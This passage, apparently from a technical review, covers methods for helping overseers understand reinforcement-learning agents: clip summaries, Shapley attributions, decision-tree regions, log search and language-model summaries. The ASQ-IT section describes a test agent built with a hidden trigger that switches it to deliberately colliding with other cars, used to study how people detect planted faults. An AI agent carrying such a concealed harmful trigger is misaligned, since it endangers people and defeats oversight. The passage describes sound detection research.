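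The number of clusters was also partly a choice. The silhouette coefficient favoured 14, but Sequeira and Gervasio chose five as a better balance between the number of clusters and their size. *Learning from the Test* (2026) grouped failing trajectories in a similar way, directly from the states, and stopped merging at 10, 20 or 30 per cent of the largest merging distance. Higher thresholds gave fewer patterns, but the simulated walking robot Walker2D still had hundreds at 30 per cent. An overseer should therefore not take the number of clusters as the number of things an agent can do.

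### Attributing a score to features of the scene

Once a score has identified an unusual moment, the overseer will want to know which features of the scene are associated with it. *IxDRL* uses SHAP values for this, which apply the Shapley value from game theory. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in a prediction when that feature becomes known, taken over all the orders in which the features could become known.

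In an invented example, the average confidence in using the aircraft is 0.4. The prediction is 0.1 if we know only that the aircraft have turned away from the headquarters, 0.3 if we know only that the ground troops are under fire, and −0.2 if we know both. The first fact lowers the prediction by 0.3 if it is added first and by 0.5 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, −0.4. The second fact lowers it by 0.1 or 0.3, so its value is −0.2. The two values add up to −0.6, the full change from 0.4 to −0.2.

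The calculation needs features that a person can understand, unlike pixels. For StarCraft II, Sequeira and Gervasio extracted 529 features describing the scene, such as the size of each force and its distance from the headquarters. They then trained a separate model, made of many small decision trees, to predict each of the agent's 13 scores from these features. The 13 scores include confidence and riskiness for each of the four unit types as well as overall. The models predicted most scores well, but not goal conduciveness or incongruity, which depend on several time steps.

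Across all the runs, the features that most influenced the value score were the distance to the headquarters, the health of both armies and whether the agent was attacking the headquarters. In one run, confidence about the aircraft dropped suddenly around time step 85. The SHAP values and the replay both showed that the aircraft had turned away from the headquarters while the ground troops were attacking enemy infantry. Sequeira and Gervasio concluded that the aircraft had to help the ground troops, which is not how the agent usually uses the aircraft.

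SHAP values of this kind explain the separate model's predictions. A feature can get a high value because it tends to accompany low confidence, even if the agent's network ignores it. Sequeira and Gervasio also tested the models leniently. They set aside a random 20 per cent of the time steps, so a test step usually had near-identical neighbours from the same run in the training data. Setting aside whole runs would be stricter. The amount of data is also unclear, because 80 per cent of 1,000 runs averaging 160 steps is 128,000 steps, about a tenth of the 1.3 million reported.

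SVERL, a more direct method, applies Shapley values to the agent itself. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes three things SVERL can explain: the agent's behaviour, the return that results, and the return the agent predicts. If an agent jumps with probability 0.9 when it observes every feature and 0.3 when it observes none, the Shapley values for its behaviour divide the 0.6 difference among the features. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) develops all three explanations within one framework.

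No one tested whether the seven scores, the clusters or the SHAP values help people. Sequeira and colleagues say they did not run a user study, as does the later toolkit paper. The researchers who built the system interpreted the clusters themselves.

### When the network's estimates are wrong

Scores taken from a network describe its estimates, which may be wrong, and the scores are not good at revealing this. Suppose the value function is too high by the same amount, c, in every state. The prediction error becomes

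r + γ(V(s) + c) − (V(previous s) + c),

which differs from the correct one by only −(1 − γ)c. With γ = 0.99, an overestimate of 100 points lowers the prediction error by a single point per step. Incongruity would stay close to zero, and the value score would not change at all, because it depends only on a state's position within the range. The earlier check of V(s) against the rewards that followed would reveal the mistake.

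A policy network also outputs action probabilities for images unlike any in its training, and these can favour one action as strongly as the probabilities for familiar images do. High confidence may therefore reflect either extensive training on similar images or an arbitrary response to an unfamiliar one. Familiarity could help distinguish these cases, but it was available for only one of the three agents, Hopper.

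### TripleTree

The second way to handle states that never repeat is to divide the state space into regions. In *TRIPLETREE*, Bewley and Lawry (2021) do this with a decision tree, without access to the agent's networks. They record states, actions and rewards, and calculate the value of each state from the discounted rewards that followed it. The features must be meaningful quantities, such as position or speed, so the method does not apply directly to images.

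The tree starts with all the recorded states in one region and splits it at a threshold on one feature, such as a speed of 0.045. It keeps splitting the resulting regions until it reaches a set number of regions. Each final region, or leaf, is a box in the state space. The algorithm chooses splits that make the states on each side more alike in the agent's action, the value, and how the state changes by the next time step. The quality of a split is a weighted sum of these three improvements, each as a share of the variability in the whole log.

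Suppose a log contains 100 states, and the agent accelerates in 50 and brakes in 50. A split puts 45 accelerating and 15 braking states in one group, and 5 accelerating and 35 braking states in the other. The Gini impurity, the chance that two random draws from a group show different actions, falls from 0.5 to an average of 0.31, a reduction of 37.5 per cent. Suppose the split also reduces the variance of the values by 60 per cent and that of the changes by 10 per cent. With weights of 0.2 for actions, 0.6 for values and 0.2 for changes, its quality is 0.2 × 0.375 + 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.455. The algorithm that builds the tree compares this with the quality of every other possible split.

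Bewley and Lawry also estimate the probability of moving from one leaf to another. They count each unbroken stay in a leaf once and record the average length of these stays separately. Dijkstra's algorithm can then find likely routes between leaves, as it did between observations in Frogger.

They first tested the method on a vehicle that drives along a straight road with a wall at each end. They gave it four different sets of rewards and collected 10,000 observations for each. With up to 200 leaves, a tree that gave equal weight to actions, changes and values predicted actions and changes almost as well as trees built to predict only one of them. It was clearly worse at predicting values, so they settled on a higher weight for value.

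The leaves also explain actions in terms of the features. For example, the vehicle accelerates to the right because its position is between 1.1 and 1.32 and its speed is between 0.021 and 0.045, and it would do the opposite if its speed were 0.045 or more. This explanation is true of the tree, but it applies to the agent only to the extent that the tree predicts the agent's actions correctly.

The harder test was LunarLander, in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. The agent observes eight quantities and controls two engines. Bewley and Lawry built a tree with 450 leaves from 100,000 observations. The tree's errors stayed well above zero, especially for the changes from one step to the next, but it exposed a flaw in an agent with high returns. The task is symmetrical, yet the agent did better when it approached from the left. When it approached from the right, it took a wider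 path and sometimes missed the landing zone, then had to shuffle along the ground to reach it.

### Newer ways to form regions

A box is easy to describe, but a policy may change along slanted or curved boundaries. *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies* (2025) instead gives each region a centre and assigns every state to the region with the nearest centre. Within each region, a simple linear function imitates the agent. The algorithm splits regions where the imitation performs badly and merges neighbouring regions that have similar functions.

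*Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) uses the agent's critic, the network that estimates Q-values, to decide where to add regions. The algorithm finds states that are far from their region's centre and in which the critic gives the imitation's action a low value. It clusters these states and places new centres in the middle of the clusters.

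In MountainCar, a car too weak to drive straight up a hill has to back up the opposite slope first to gain speed. Three linear functions were enough to control it, and they are short enough to check by hand. In the middle region, the force is −1.846x + 39.945v − 1.567, where x is the position and v is the velocity. At x = −0.573, a stationary car gets a force of −0.51, to the left, and a car already moving right at 0.02 gets +0.29, to the right. The function therefore builds up the car's swing, and an overseer can calculate the force at any other speed in the same way.

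The table gives averages over 20 runs. The last column is for a variant that places new centres at random.

| Task | Return of the original agent | Return of the imitation | Regions | Regions with random centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleGoal | 15.2 | 13.5 | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| MountainCar | 93.7 | 90.8 | 5.8 | 14.4 |
| LunarLander | 161.8 | 154.8 | 55.9 | 152.0 |
| BipedalWalker | 313.0 | 226.0 | 116.7 | 363.8 |

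Using the critic makes many regions unnecessary, but on BipedalWalker the imitation loses 28 per cent of the return, so the regions there describe a noticeably worse policy than the one the overseer has to judge. Deproost and colleagues also concede that the boundaries between regions may be too complex to give insight. The algorithm ranks states by the value of the imitation's action without subtracting the value of the agent's own action, so it may add regions where every action is bad and the imitation does as well as the agent.

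Other methods group states by what a network computes from them, which makes these methods suitable for images. *Behavior Graphs* (Bauer, Thumm and colleagues, 2026) clusters the internal representations of robot policies that learned by imitating people. It averages the representations over short time windows, reduces them to fewer dimensions and sorts them into as many behaviours as the user chooses. The paper compares the resulting segments with subtasks marked by the opening and closing of the robot's gripper. The policy's representations matched the subtasks best, but still poorly, scoring 0.23 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The robot's joint and position readings scored 0.13, and a general-purpose image network scored 0.11.

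*Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) links states that often follow each other or lie close together, then divides the resulting graph into clusters. For HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the clusters corresponded to slow walking, fast running and transitions that led to instability. Saulières describes a method by Bekkemoen and Langseth that groups states by their attention maps and links the groups in a policy graph. Attention maps mark the parts of the input that matter to the agent.

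### When a region mixes unlike states

Visit counts and evenness work again when they are computed over regions instead of states, but mistakes in the grouping make them misleading. Suppose a region contains equal numbers of states just before a left-hand bend and just before a right-hand bend. The agent steers correctly every time, but the region's actions are split 50:50 and have an evenness of 1, so an overseer would wrongly conclude that the agent is indecisive. Grouping can also hide a real problem, which is more dangerous. If 95 states in a region are worth 3,000 each and 5 are worth −1,000 each, the average is 2,800, and the region looks safe despite the 5 bad states.

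*Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) groups states only if each action has nearly the same Q-value in all of them under the best possible policy. In the example of the bends, steering left might be worth 100 before one bend and 20 before the other, so the states would stay separate. But an overseer seldom knows these Q-values, and using the agent's estimates instead makes the grouping depend on the network again. TripleTree at least records how much the actions, values and changes vary within each leaf, so an overseer can see which averages to distrust.

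Mixed regions also distort routes because, as with Frogger's shared observations, the next region may depend on how the agent reached the current one. Bauer and colleagues offer an alternative, a prefix tree with a separate branch for every order in which the behaviours occur. This avoids showing routes the agent never took, but the tree grows with the number of different orders.

When a tree or clustering algorithm forms its regions from a log, every region contains at least one recorded state, so coverage of that log is always 100 per cent. To get a useful figure, the overseer has to define the regions from other data, such as the training log or other agents' runs, and then check which regions the test runs reach. The nearest-centre rule assigns every new state to a region, even if the state is far from that region's centre. Recording this distance would show when the agent has reached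 a state that the regions do not describe.

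## How are the findings shown to people, and do people understand them?

The analyses described so far produce lists of states and numbers, which mean little to someone who has never watched the agent. Researchers have presented these results as video clips, graphs, searchable collections of episodes and written summaries. All of these leave out most of the log, so researchers need to test with people whether what remains gives an accurate impression of the agent.

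### Choosing clips by importance

A highlight is a short clip of the agent's behaviour around a selected moment. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) defines a summary as k such clips, each covering l consecutive states. The number of clips has to be small because nobody can watch the agent in every possible state.

The best-known way of choosing the clips is HIGHLIGHTS, which Dan Amir and Ofra Amir published in 2018. It looks for states in which the choice of action matters a lot, and measures this importance by the gap between the best and the worst Q-value:

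I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

Suppose a frog's four moves are worth 3,000, 2,800, 2,800 and 2,700, which gives the state an importance of 300. If a car then arrives to the north and lowers the value of going north from 3,000 to 700, the importance rises to 2,100, so HIGHLIGHTS would be more likely to show the moment with the car.

The formula uses only the values of the best and worst moves. It therefore gives a state with three moves worth 3,000 and one worth 0 the same importance as a state with one move worth 3,000 and three worth 0, although it is much easier to choose badly in the second. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) raises a related objection. In a small version of Pacman, the states rated most important were those right beside the food. Whether Pacman eats the food or walks away makes a big difference there, but hardly anyone would need guidance on what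 to do.

The Q-values also come from the agent. If the agent wrongly treats a dangerous state as harmless, its moves there all have similar Q-values, so the state gets a low importance score. The summary can then leave out the states where the agent's estimates are worst.

Sequeira and Gervasio describe how Amir and Amir tested HIGHLIGHTS by showing people clips of three Pacman agents that had trained for different lengths of time. Clips of important states helped viewers judge which agents were better, compared with clips chosen in other ways.

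Three agents with different amounts of training may be easy to compare. According to *I Don't Think So* (2021), two agents of very different ability can produce similar summaries if they act alike in the important states. If the summaries show different situations, viewers cannot tell what one agent would have done in the situations shown for the other. The paper addresses this by selecting states in which the two agents disagree.

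### Choosing clips by interestingness element

Sequeira and Gervasio also showed clips, but chose them using their own elements, such as local maxima, rare observations and states with uncertain choices, instead of importance. Each clip lasts 21 time steps, or about five seconds, with ten steps before the selected moment and ten after it. The clips fade in and out because people in early trials sometimes failed to notice which moment they were supposed to watch.

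Within an element, the program prefers extreme cases, such as the most frequent observation. It also tries to make the clips differ from one another. When it already has k clips and finds another candidate, it considers the k + 1 moments together and keeps the k that maximise

(largest distance between two clips) × (smallest distance between two clips).

For Frogger, the distance was the difference in game score. Suppose scores are rescaled so that the maximum is 1, and the program has three clips at 0, 0.1 and 0.5 and finds a fourth at 0.9. Keeping 0, 0.5 and 0.9 gives 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. The next best choice, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, gives 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, so the program drops the clip at 0.1.

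This distance spreads the clips over different stages of the game. But two moments with the same score count as identical, even if one shows the road and the other the river. An agent that never reaches a lilypad may also have a score that hardly changes, in which case the distance barely distinguishes between its moments.

For the likely routes from a minimum to a maximum, the program makes a single longer clip of up to 80 time steps. Viewers see the agent go from a bad situation to a good one without watching a whole game.

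### The design of the Frogger study

Sequeira and Gervasio used these clips to test whether people could judge the optimized, high-vision and fear-water agents correctly. They compared 11 kinds of summary. Six kinds each contained four clips of a single element: maxima, minima, certain choices, uncertain choices, frequent observations or infrequent observations. Three mixed two clips from each end of a scale, such as two frequent and two infrequent observations. Another had one clip of each of the six elements, and the last was a single sequence from a minimum to a maximum.

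They recruited 82 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and excluded five who had answered most of a quiz about the game wrongly or finished in under six minutes. Each of the remaining 77 saw six of the 11 kinds of summary, chosen at random, so each kind had between 36 and 50 viewers. For each kind, they watched videos of all three agents side by side and then answered five questions about every agent:

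- In which regions of the screen does it normally spend more time?
- In which regions does it need more practice?
- Can it reach advanced levels?
- Does it need help to get better at the game?
- How confident are you in your answers?

The regions were the river, the middle grass, the road and the bottom strip. For the last three questions, people chose a number from 1 to 5.

Sequeira and Gervasio checked the first four answers against the 2,000 test games. The true answers were the share of time the agent spent in each region, its deaths in each region, the average level it reached and the average number of lives it lost. They converted the answers and the results into shares and measured the difference between them with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 to 1 and which they also used to find contradictory values.

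They calculated the shares with a Boltzmann distribution, which makes each share proportional to the exponential of the value. If viewers gave the three agents average ratings of 4, 3 and 2 for reaching advanced levels, the shares would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The true average levels of 4.6, 2.0 and 1.0 give shares of 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, so the divergence between the two sets of shares would be 0.07. If viewers had rated all three agents the same, it would be 0.28.

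With this simple version of the formula, ratings between 1 and 5 cannot produce a divergence above about 0.82. The study reports one of 0.92, so its calculation must have enlarged differences more than the example does. The divergences are therefore better for ranking the summaries than for measuring how wrong the viewers were.

### What viewers got right and wrong

The table gives the divergences, where lower is better. The two region columns are averages over the three agents, calculated from the study's figures. The last two columns measure whether viewers judged the agents correctly relative to one another.

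| Clips in the summary | Time in each region | Practice in each region | Relative level | Relative need for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxima | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Minima | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Certain choices | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Uncertain choices | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Frequent | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Infrequent | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Maxima and minima | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
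| Certain and uncertain | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Frequent and infrequent | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| One of each element | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| One sequence | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

No kind of summary worked for every agent and question. Minima gave viewers an accurate idea of where the fear-water agent spends its time, with a divergence of 0.03, but a much less accurate one for the optimized agent (0.45) and the high-vision agent (0.60). The single sequence was almost perfect for the optimized agent (0.01) but much worse for the high-vision agent (0.37).

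Summaries of only bad moments (minima) made the agents look alike. Viewers underestimated the optimized agent and thought the fear-water agent's limitations were much like those of the others. Summaries of only good moments (maxima) also misled viewers in some cases, giving them a poor idea of where the high-vision and fear-water agents spend their time (0.70 and 0.60).

Frequent observations alone gave the best result in the table for relative level but the worst for the need for help. Infrequent observations alone gave the worst result for relative level and one of the best for the need for help. This is probably because ordinary moments show how far an agent usually gets, while rare moments are more likely to show it failing. Showing two clips of each gave a divergence of 0.06 on both questions and the best result on practice.

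Sequeira and Gervasio conclude that a summary should balance good and bad moments, but their figures only partly support this. Clips of certain choices, which they count among the good moments, did about as well as the frequent and infrequent mixture on relative ability, with divergences of 0.09 and 0.02. The single sequence also did about as well. They published no margins of error for the divergences, so small differences between the best summaries may be due to chance.

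Showing one clip of each element did not combine their strengths. Viewers of this summary misjudged the agents' relative levels and were the least confident in their answers. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest that the variety confused people, and that the bad moments, which made up half the clips, led them to underestimate the agents. Yet these viewers were second best at identifying where the agents spend their time. Viewers of the single sequence were the most confident. Confidence differed notably only between these two groups, and the kind of summary had no significant overall effect on it.

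### The fear-water agent's missing weakness

The fear-water agent's problem is that it will not jump onto the logs. According to Sequeira and Gervasio, none of the summaries conveyed this, and viewers thought the agent needed equal practice everywhere. Sequeira and Gervasio attribute this to the agent's monotonous behaviour, which left the analysis with few distinct moments to show.

The study's scoring method cannot settle this question. It uses the number of deaths in each region as the true measure of how much practice the agent needs there. The fear-water agent never died in the river because it never entered it, so a viewer who correctly ticked "river" would have raised the divergence. The count also excludes lives lost to the move limit, which make up 40 per cent of the fear-water agent's losses and most of the high-vision agent's.

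Sequeira and Gervasio's second comparison, between people's ratings of each agent and that agent's own results, has a similar flaw. They modelled both as bell curves and computed the Hellinger distance between them, which also runs from 0 to 1. For the fear-water agent, the distance was 0.98 or 0.99, whichever summary people saw. But this agent reached level 1 and lost three lives in every test game, so its results have no spread. The distance between a curve with almost no spread and a wide one is close to 1 even if their averages agree. These figures therefore do not show that viewers misjudged the agent.

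Other features of the study limit what an overseer can learn from it. Sequeira and Gervasio wanted people to think they were watching humans, so the instructions called the agents "players". The instructions also described the players as different each time, so that people would not carry over what they had learned from one summary to the next. Someone who believes a person is playing may assume abilities that a program lacks, such as noticing that a log is safe. The viewers also did not know how the clips had been chosen, so those who saw only minima had no reason to think they were seeing the agent's worst moments. Because the three agents appeared side by side, the best one may have made the others look worse.

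Sequeira and Gervasio recommend adding a short description of what each clip shows and figures on overall performance. An overseer would normally have both, and might judge the agents better than these viewers did.

### Policy graphs

Clips show examples of behaviour, and the viewer has to work out the rule. A policy graph shows the pattern directly. Its nodes are abstract states, such as "car to the north", and its arrows are the transitions in the log, each labelled with how often it occurred.

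A program can answer simple questions from the same counts. In an invented example, each state on the road records whether there is a car to the north, east and west. To answer "What will you do when there is no car nearby?", the program finds the state with no cars and reports the most frequent action there by saying "I usually move north."

The question "When do you move north?" takes more work to answer. The program first lists all the states in which the agent usually moves north. Suppose there are four, written with 1 for a car and 0 for no car, in the order north, east, west: 000, 001, 010 and 011. Such a list soon becomes too long to read, so the program shortens it by merging states. The states 000 and 001 differ only in the last digit, so it doesn't matter whether there is a car to the west, and the program merges them into 00–. It merges 010 and 011 into 01– in the same way. It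 then merges 00– and 01– into 0––, which a sentence template turns into "I move north when there is no car to the north." The merging procedure is the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, which engineers also use to simplify circuits.

For "Why didn't you move north?", the program compares the current state with this rule. If the state is 101, it answers, "There is a car to the north. I move north when there is no car to the north." This answer summarises the recorded behaviour. If the agent actually responds to something that always accompanied a car to the north in the recordings, such as a shadow, the answer will be wrong when one appears without the other.

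Bradley Hayes and Julie Shah introduced templated answers of this kind for robots in 2017. Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025) point out in *ASQ-IT* that Hayes and Shah's method needs a programmer's annotations and access to the agent's code, and that the pair demonstrated it on example cases but did not test it with users.

### Graphs for teams of agents

The order of events can be unclear when several agents act at once. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) study teams in which each agent has its own policy, sees only its surroundings and shares no clock with the others. They draw a diagram of the tasks completed in an episode, with an arrow from one task to another only if the record shows which came first.

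Suppose agent 1 does task A and then task C, while agent 2 does task B and then helps with C. The diagram has arrows from A to C and from B to C, but none between A and B, because neither agent's record shows which came first. If agent 3 does D after C, the diagram needs no separate arrow from A to D, since the path through C already implies the order.

The written answers keep this uncertainty. To explain when agents complete a task, the program checks which other tasks came before it and uses "must" for those whose order is known and "may" for the rest. An answer might be that task A must be finished before agents 2 and 4 can do task C, and that task B may also need to be finished. "Must" is too strong, because the log would lead to the same answer if A were unnecessary and the team just always happened to do it first.

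In a search-and-rescue task with nine agents and seven tasks, the diagrams had 8 points and about 8 arrows, while a set of ordinary policy graphs had 534 points and 525 arrows. The difference is partly because each diagram covers one episode, while the policy graphs combined 100 episodes. In two user studies, Boggess and colleagues found that their diagrams and answers significantly improved people's accuracy in answering questions about the agents, as well as their ratings of understanding and satisfaction.

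### Searching the log

An automatic selection of episodes may leave out the ones an overseer needs to check a particular suspicion about the agent. Amitai and colleagues built ASQ-IT to find those episodes. The user describes a situation through drop-down menus and receives matching clips from the log.

The main example is a car on a four-lane motorway. A domain expert defines yes-or-no properties, such as "in lane 1" or "behind another car", and a program works out which ones hold in each recorded frame. The user then uses menus to choose properties for the start of the clip, its end and what happens in between. The menus allow 30,000 different queries for the motorway and almost 11 billion for a version of Frogger.

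ASQ-IT converts each query into linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing sequences of events. For example, a user might ask for clips in which the car starts in lane 1 behind another vehicle and stays behind one until it reaches lane 4:

lane 1 ∧ behind ∧ X(behind U lane 4)

The symbol ∧ means "and", X means "from the next frame on", and U means "until". To find a match, the program reads the log forwards until it reaches a frame where a matching clip could end, then reads backwards until it finds where the clip starts. The search needs at most two passes, and took about 0.2 seconds in tests. Users see up to four matching clips, picked at random, and can ask for more.

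The menus were a compromise made after early trials in which people typed requests in their own words. These requests were often too vague to search for, such as one for the frog that "takes time before jumping on a log".

A query that specifies how the clip ends can hide failures. If a user asks for clips in which the car moves from lane 3 to lane 1, every result will show it getting there. One participant in the later study made such a query to see whether the car would fail, and the experimenter had to explain that failures would not appear. A query that specifies only the start would return both successes and failures. An empty result is also ambiguous, because the agent may never do what the user asked for, or the log may be too short to contain it.

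### Can people use ASQ-IT, and does it help?

Amitai and colleagues first tested whether people without training in logic could understand the queries. They recruited 40 people and excluded two who finished unusually fast. The other 38 received about ten minutes of training, then matched queries with videos or written descriptions, choosing from four options each time. On four of the six questions, about 90 per cent answered correctly, and on all six they did better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Most errors came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or ignoring the condition on the middle of the clip.

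The second study tested whether the tool helps people find a fault. Amitai and colleagues built an agent that drove normally until it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen. It then switched to a policy that tried to hit other cars. Thirteen graduate students had to find the trigger. Eight used ASQ-IT, and five watched up to 40 clips selected by a version of HIGHLIGHTS that also favours variety.

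All the students first practised on an agent with a different fault. They then watched two videos of the colliding agent, proposed triggers, and used their tool to check them. Students earned 3 points for the exact trigger and 1 for a partly correct one. Before the check, they could also earn 2 points by listing the exact trigger among several guesses.

| | ASQ-IT (8 students) | HIGHLIGHTS (5 students) |
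|---|---|---|
| Average score before the check | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average score after the check | 1.88 | 1.4 |
| Students with the exact trigger at the end | 4 | 1 |

The ASQ-IT group improved and the HIGHLIGHTS group got worse, but the numbers are too small for a firm conclusion. The groups also started at different levels after seeing the same two videos. Some of the HIGHLIGHTS group's drop comes from the scoring, because students had to choose one answer at the end and could no longer earn 2 points for a list that contained the right one.

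The students' comments explain the difference better than the scores do. ASQ-IT users could test an idea by asking for clips with the suspected trigger and clips without it. HIGHLIGHTS users had to wait for a useful example. They complained that the clips often showed the moments before a crash but not what had triggered it, as one would expect from a method that selects states by the gap between action values. One said that even 100 videos would not help, because the videos kept showing the same behaviour and gave no chance to refute a guess.

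The test suited ASQ-IT in that the trigger combined two properties that were both in the menus. Some students guessed that the fault involved the car's speed, which the menus did not include, so they could not have confirmed their guess even if it had been right. An overseer who uses the tool depends on the expert to include the properties that matter.

Amitai and colleagues suggest that people could start with HIGHLIGHTS to get a general impression of the agent, then use ASQ-IT to study it more closely. This seems sensible, since a person who has never seen the agent will not know what to ask.

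### Summaries written by a language model

A language model can write an overall description of the agent from the log. Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025), in *SySLLM*, tested this in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with keys, doors and obstacles. Their method works as follows:

1. They run the agent for 50 episodes.
2. A program with fixed rules turns every observation and action into a phrase, such as a description of where the key is, followed by "turn left".
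3. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, receives these phrases with a description of the task and writes ten summaries of the agent's behaviour.
4. A second model converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The program averages the ten lists and picks the summary that is fifth closest to the average.

Admoni and colleagues chose the fifth of the ten summaries because summaries very close to the average tend to be too general, and those far from it too specific. Choosing a summary this way does not test whether its statements are true, so a false statement that appears in all ten will also appear in the chosen one.

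A long log may not fit into the model's input. In *From Actions to Words*, Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026) therefore had the model summarise parts of the log separately and then summarise the summaries. This let them include Crafter, a game of survival and tool-making with much longer episodes. Each round of summarising can drop a rare event, which may be what the overseer most needs to know about.

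### Checking for invented claims

Language models can produce plausible statements that have no basis in their input. Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues require such explanations to be true to the agent's behaviour and to fit how the environment works.

To check their summaries, Admoni and colleagues asked six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning to watch about two minutes of video of an agent and describe its behaviour. They split each description into points and calculated the fraction that also appeared in the model's summary, counting a partial match as half. The average score over six agents was 0.81.

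The experts then judged whether the points in the summary that they had not made themselves were correct. When these points were counted together with the earlier matches, the summaries scored 0.82 for accuracy. They lost nearly a fifth of the possible credit, although Admoni and colleagues describe invented claims as minimal. For example, all three experts who assessed one agent rejected the claim that it often checks for walls on adjacent tiles.

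The experts had seen only two minutes of each agent, so they may have rejected some claims that were true of the 50 episodes and accepted others that only sounded right. A program could check some of the statements. For example, one summary gives an agent's typical episode length as 15 to 25 steps, and the average in 500 test episodes was 20.25. The same summary describes the agent's rewards as nearly maximal, although they averaged 0.73 and the agent failed in 7 per cent of those episodes.

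Claims about behaviour can be tested in the same way if someone first makes them measurable. For example, "turns towards the nearest key" can be measured as the share of steps with a key in view in which the agent turned towards the nearest one. Admoni and colleagues suggest adding clips to the text so that readers can see each pattern for themselves. Clips would support a claim better if the program picked them at random from all the relevant moments, as ASQ-IT does, because almost any claim has a few examples that fit it.

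### Preferring an explanation and understanding the agent

The same researchers also compared their text summaries with HIGHLIGHTS videos in a study with 192 people, after excluding eight of the 200 recruited. The three agents had to unlock a door. One went efficiently for the key and the door, one could see only a 3-by-3 area, and one acted at random.

In the first part, people watched two minutes of an agent's full episodes, then read the text and watched the highlights. They rated the text higher than the highlights on every scale, including clarity, accuracy and usefulness, and 75.5 per cent thought it was better for understanding the agent's behaviour.

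The second part measured understanding directly. People received either a text or a video summary of an agent and had to pick out that agent from three short videos. Both groups did better than guessing, and their accuracy did not differ significantly for any of the three agents. For the short-sighted agent, however, text readers were significantly more confident than video viewers.

The participants' comments suggest why they liked the text. One wrote that it explained why the agent turned at odd moments. But the language model received only descriptions of what the agent observed and did, so the reasons it gave for the agent's behaviour are guesses. A fluent guess can satisfy readers as much as a correct explanation, so an overseer who judges explanations by how satisfying they are would not notice which ones were guesses.

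Testing whether people can predict the agent's behaviour gives better evidence of understanding than asking them to rate the explanation, because people can rate an explanation highly and still hold a false belief about the agent. If they correctly predict what the agent will do in a situation they have not seen, they have learned something true about it from the explanation.

If an agent moves north in 80 per cent of all states, people who always answer "north" in a prediction test will be right 80 per cent of the time without understanding anything. The test therefore needs enough states in which the agent does something else, and a comparison group that has seen no explanation. The states must also be new to the participants, or the test will measure how well they remember the clips.

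Matching a summary to one of three agents is a weaker test of understanding, because people may succeed just by noticing that one agent moves aimlessly. In the ASQ-IT study, people searched for a planted fault, which is closer to an overseer's task and has a definite right answer, but only 13 people took part. In the Frogger study, people judged past performance, and a person can know that an agent plays badly without knowing what it will do next.

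A direct test would be easy to set up for the fear-water agent. Viewers could look at a still picture of a frog at the edge of the river, with a log within reach, and predict whether the frog will jump. Running the simulation from that moment would show whether they were right.

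## How do the findings guide retraining and control?

An overseer who finds a weakness in an agent can train it further, change its rewards or sensors, or have a person take over where it is weak. Sequeira and Gervasio mention all these options but state that their analyses do not prescribe any particular intervention, so the overseer has to work out the remedy from the finding.

### From a finding to a remedy

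| Finding in the log | Possible remedy | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| A state is rare | Start more training episodes there | Whether the state can occur in use |
| The choice of action is uncertain | Advice or demonstrations from a person | Whether the actions differ much in value |
| The agent has an unexpected goal | Change the reward | Whether the value estimate is accurate |
| Transitions are hard to predict | Better sensors, or a memory of earlier observations | Whether the cause is real chance |
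| Prediction errors are large | More training | Whether the errors are still shrinking |

If the simulator can start episodes in a rare state, the agent can get more practice there without extra episodes. Suppose the state comes up in 1 of 100 ordinary episodes. If one training episode in ten starts in it, about 109 of 1,000 episodes will include it, instead of about 10.

More training is a sensible response to prediction errors only if the errors have been falling. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest tracking the average error during training. If it stays level or rises, the agent may not be learning properly, or its observations may leave out what it needs to predict the outcome. The remedy for the second problem is to change the sensors. This can mean letting the agent see less. The high-vision agent, for example, would probably play better if it could not detect distant cars.

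Before changing a reward, the overseer needs to know what the agent expects to gain or lose, and when. Ruggeri, Russo and Inam (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, split a value estimate into the outcomes expected at each future time step. For a frog at the river, the explanation might show a high chance of drowning on the next move and almost no chance of reaching a lilypad in the ten moves after it. The method also covers actions the agent would not choose, so the overseer can compare jumping with staying on the grass.

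### Repairing the fear-water agent

The fear-water agent's unexpected goals suggest a fault in its reward. The optimized agent shows what a repaired version might look like, because the two differ only in the penalty for drowning and the initial Q-values. Sequeira and Gervasio designed the agents separately and report results for only two of the four combinations:

| Mean level reached | Initial Q-values of 5,000 | Initial Q-values of 0 |
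|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 200 | 4.6 (optimized) | Unknown |
| Penalty of 10,000 | Unknown | 1.0 (fear-water) |

The log therefore shows the fault but not the setting that caused it. A rough calculation counts only the 5,000 points a frog earns for crossing the river and the penalty for drowning. On that basis, trying to cross is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 4 per cent with the penalty of 200, and above 67 per cent with the penalty of 10,000.

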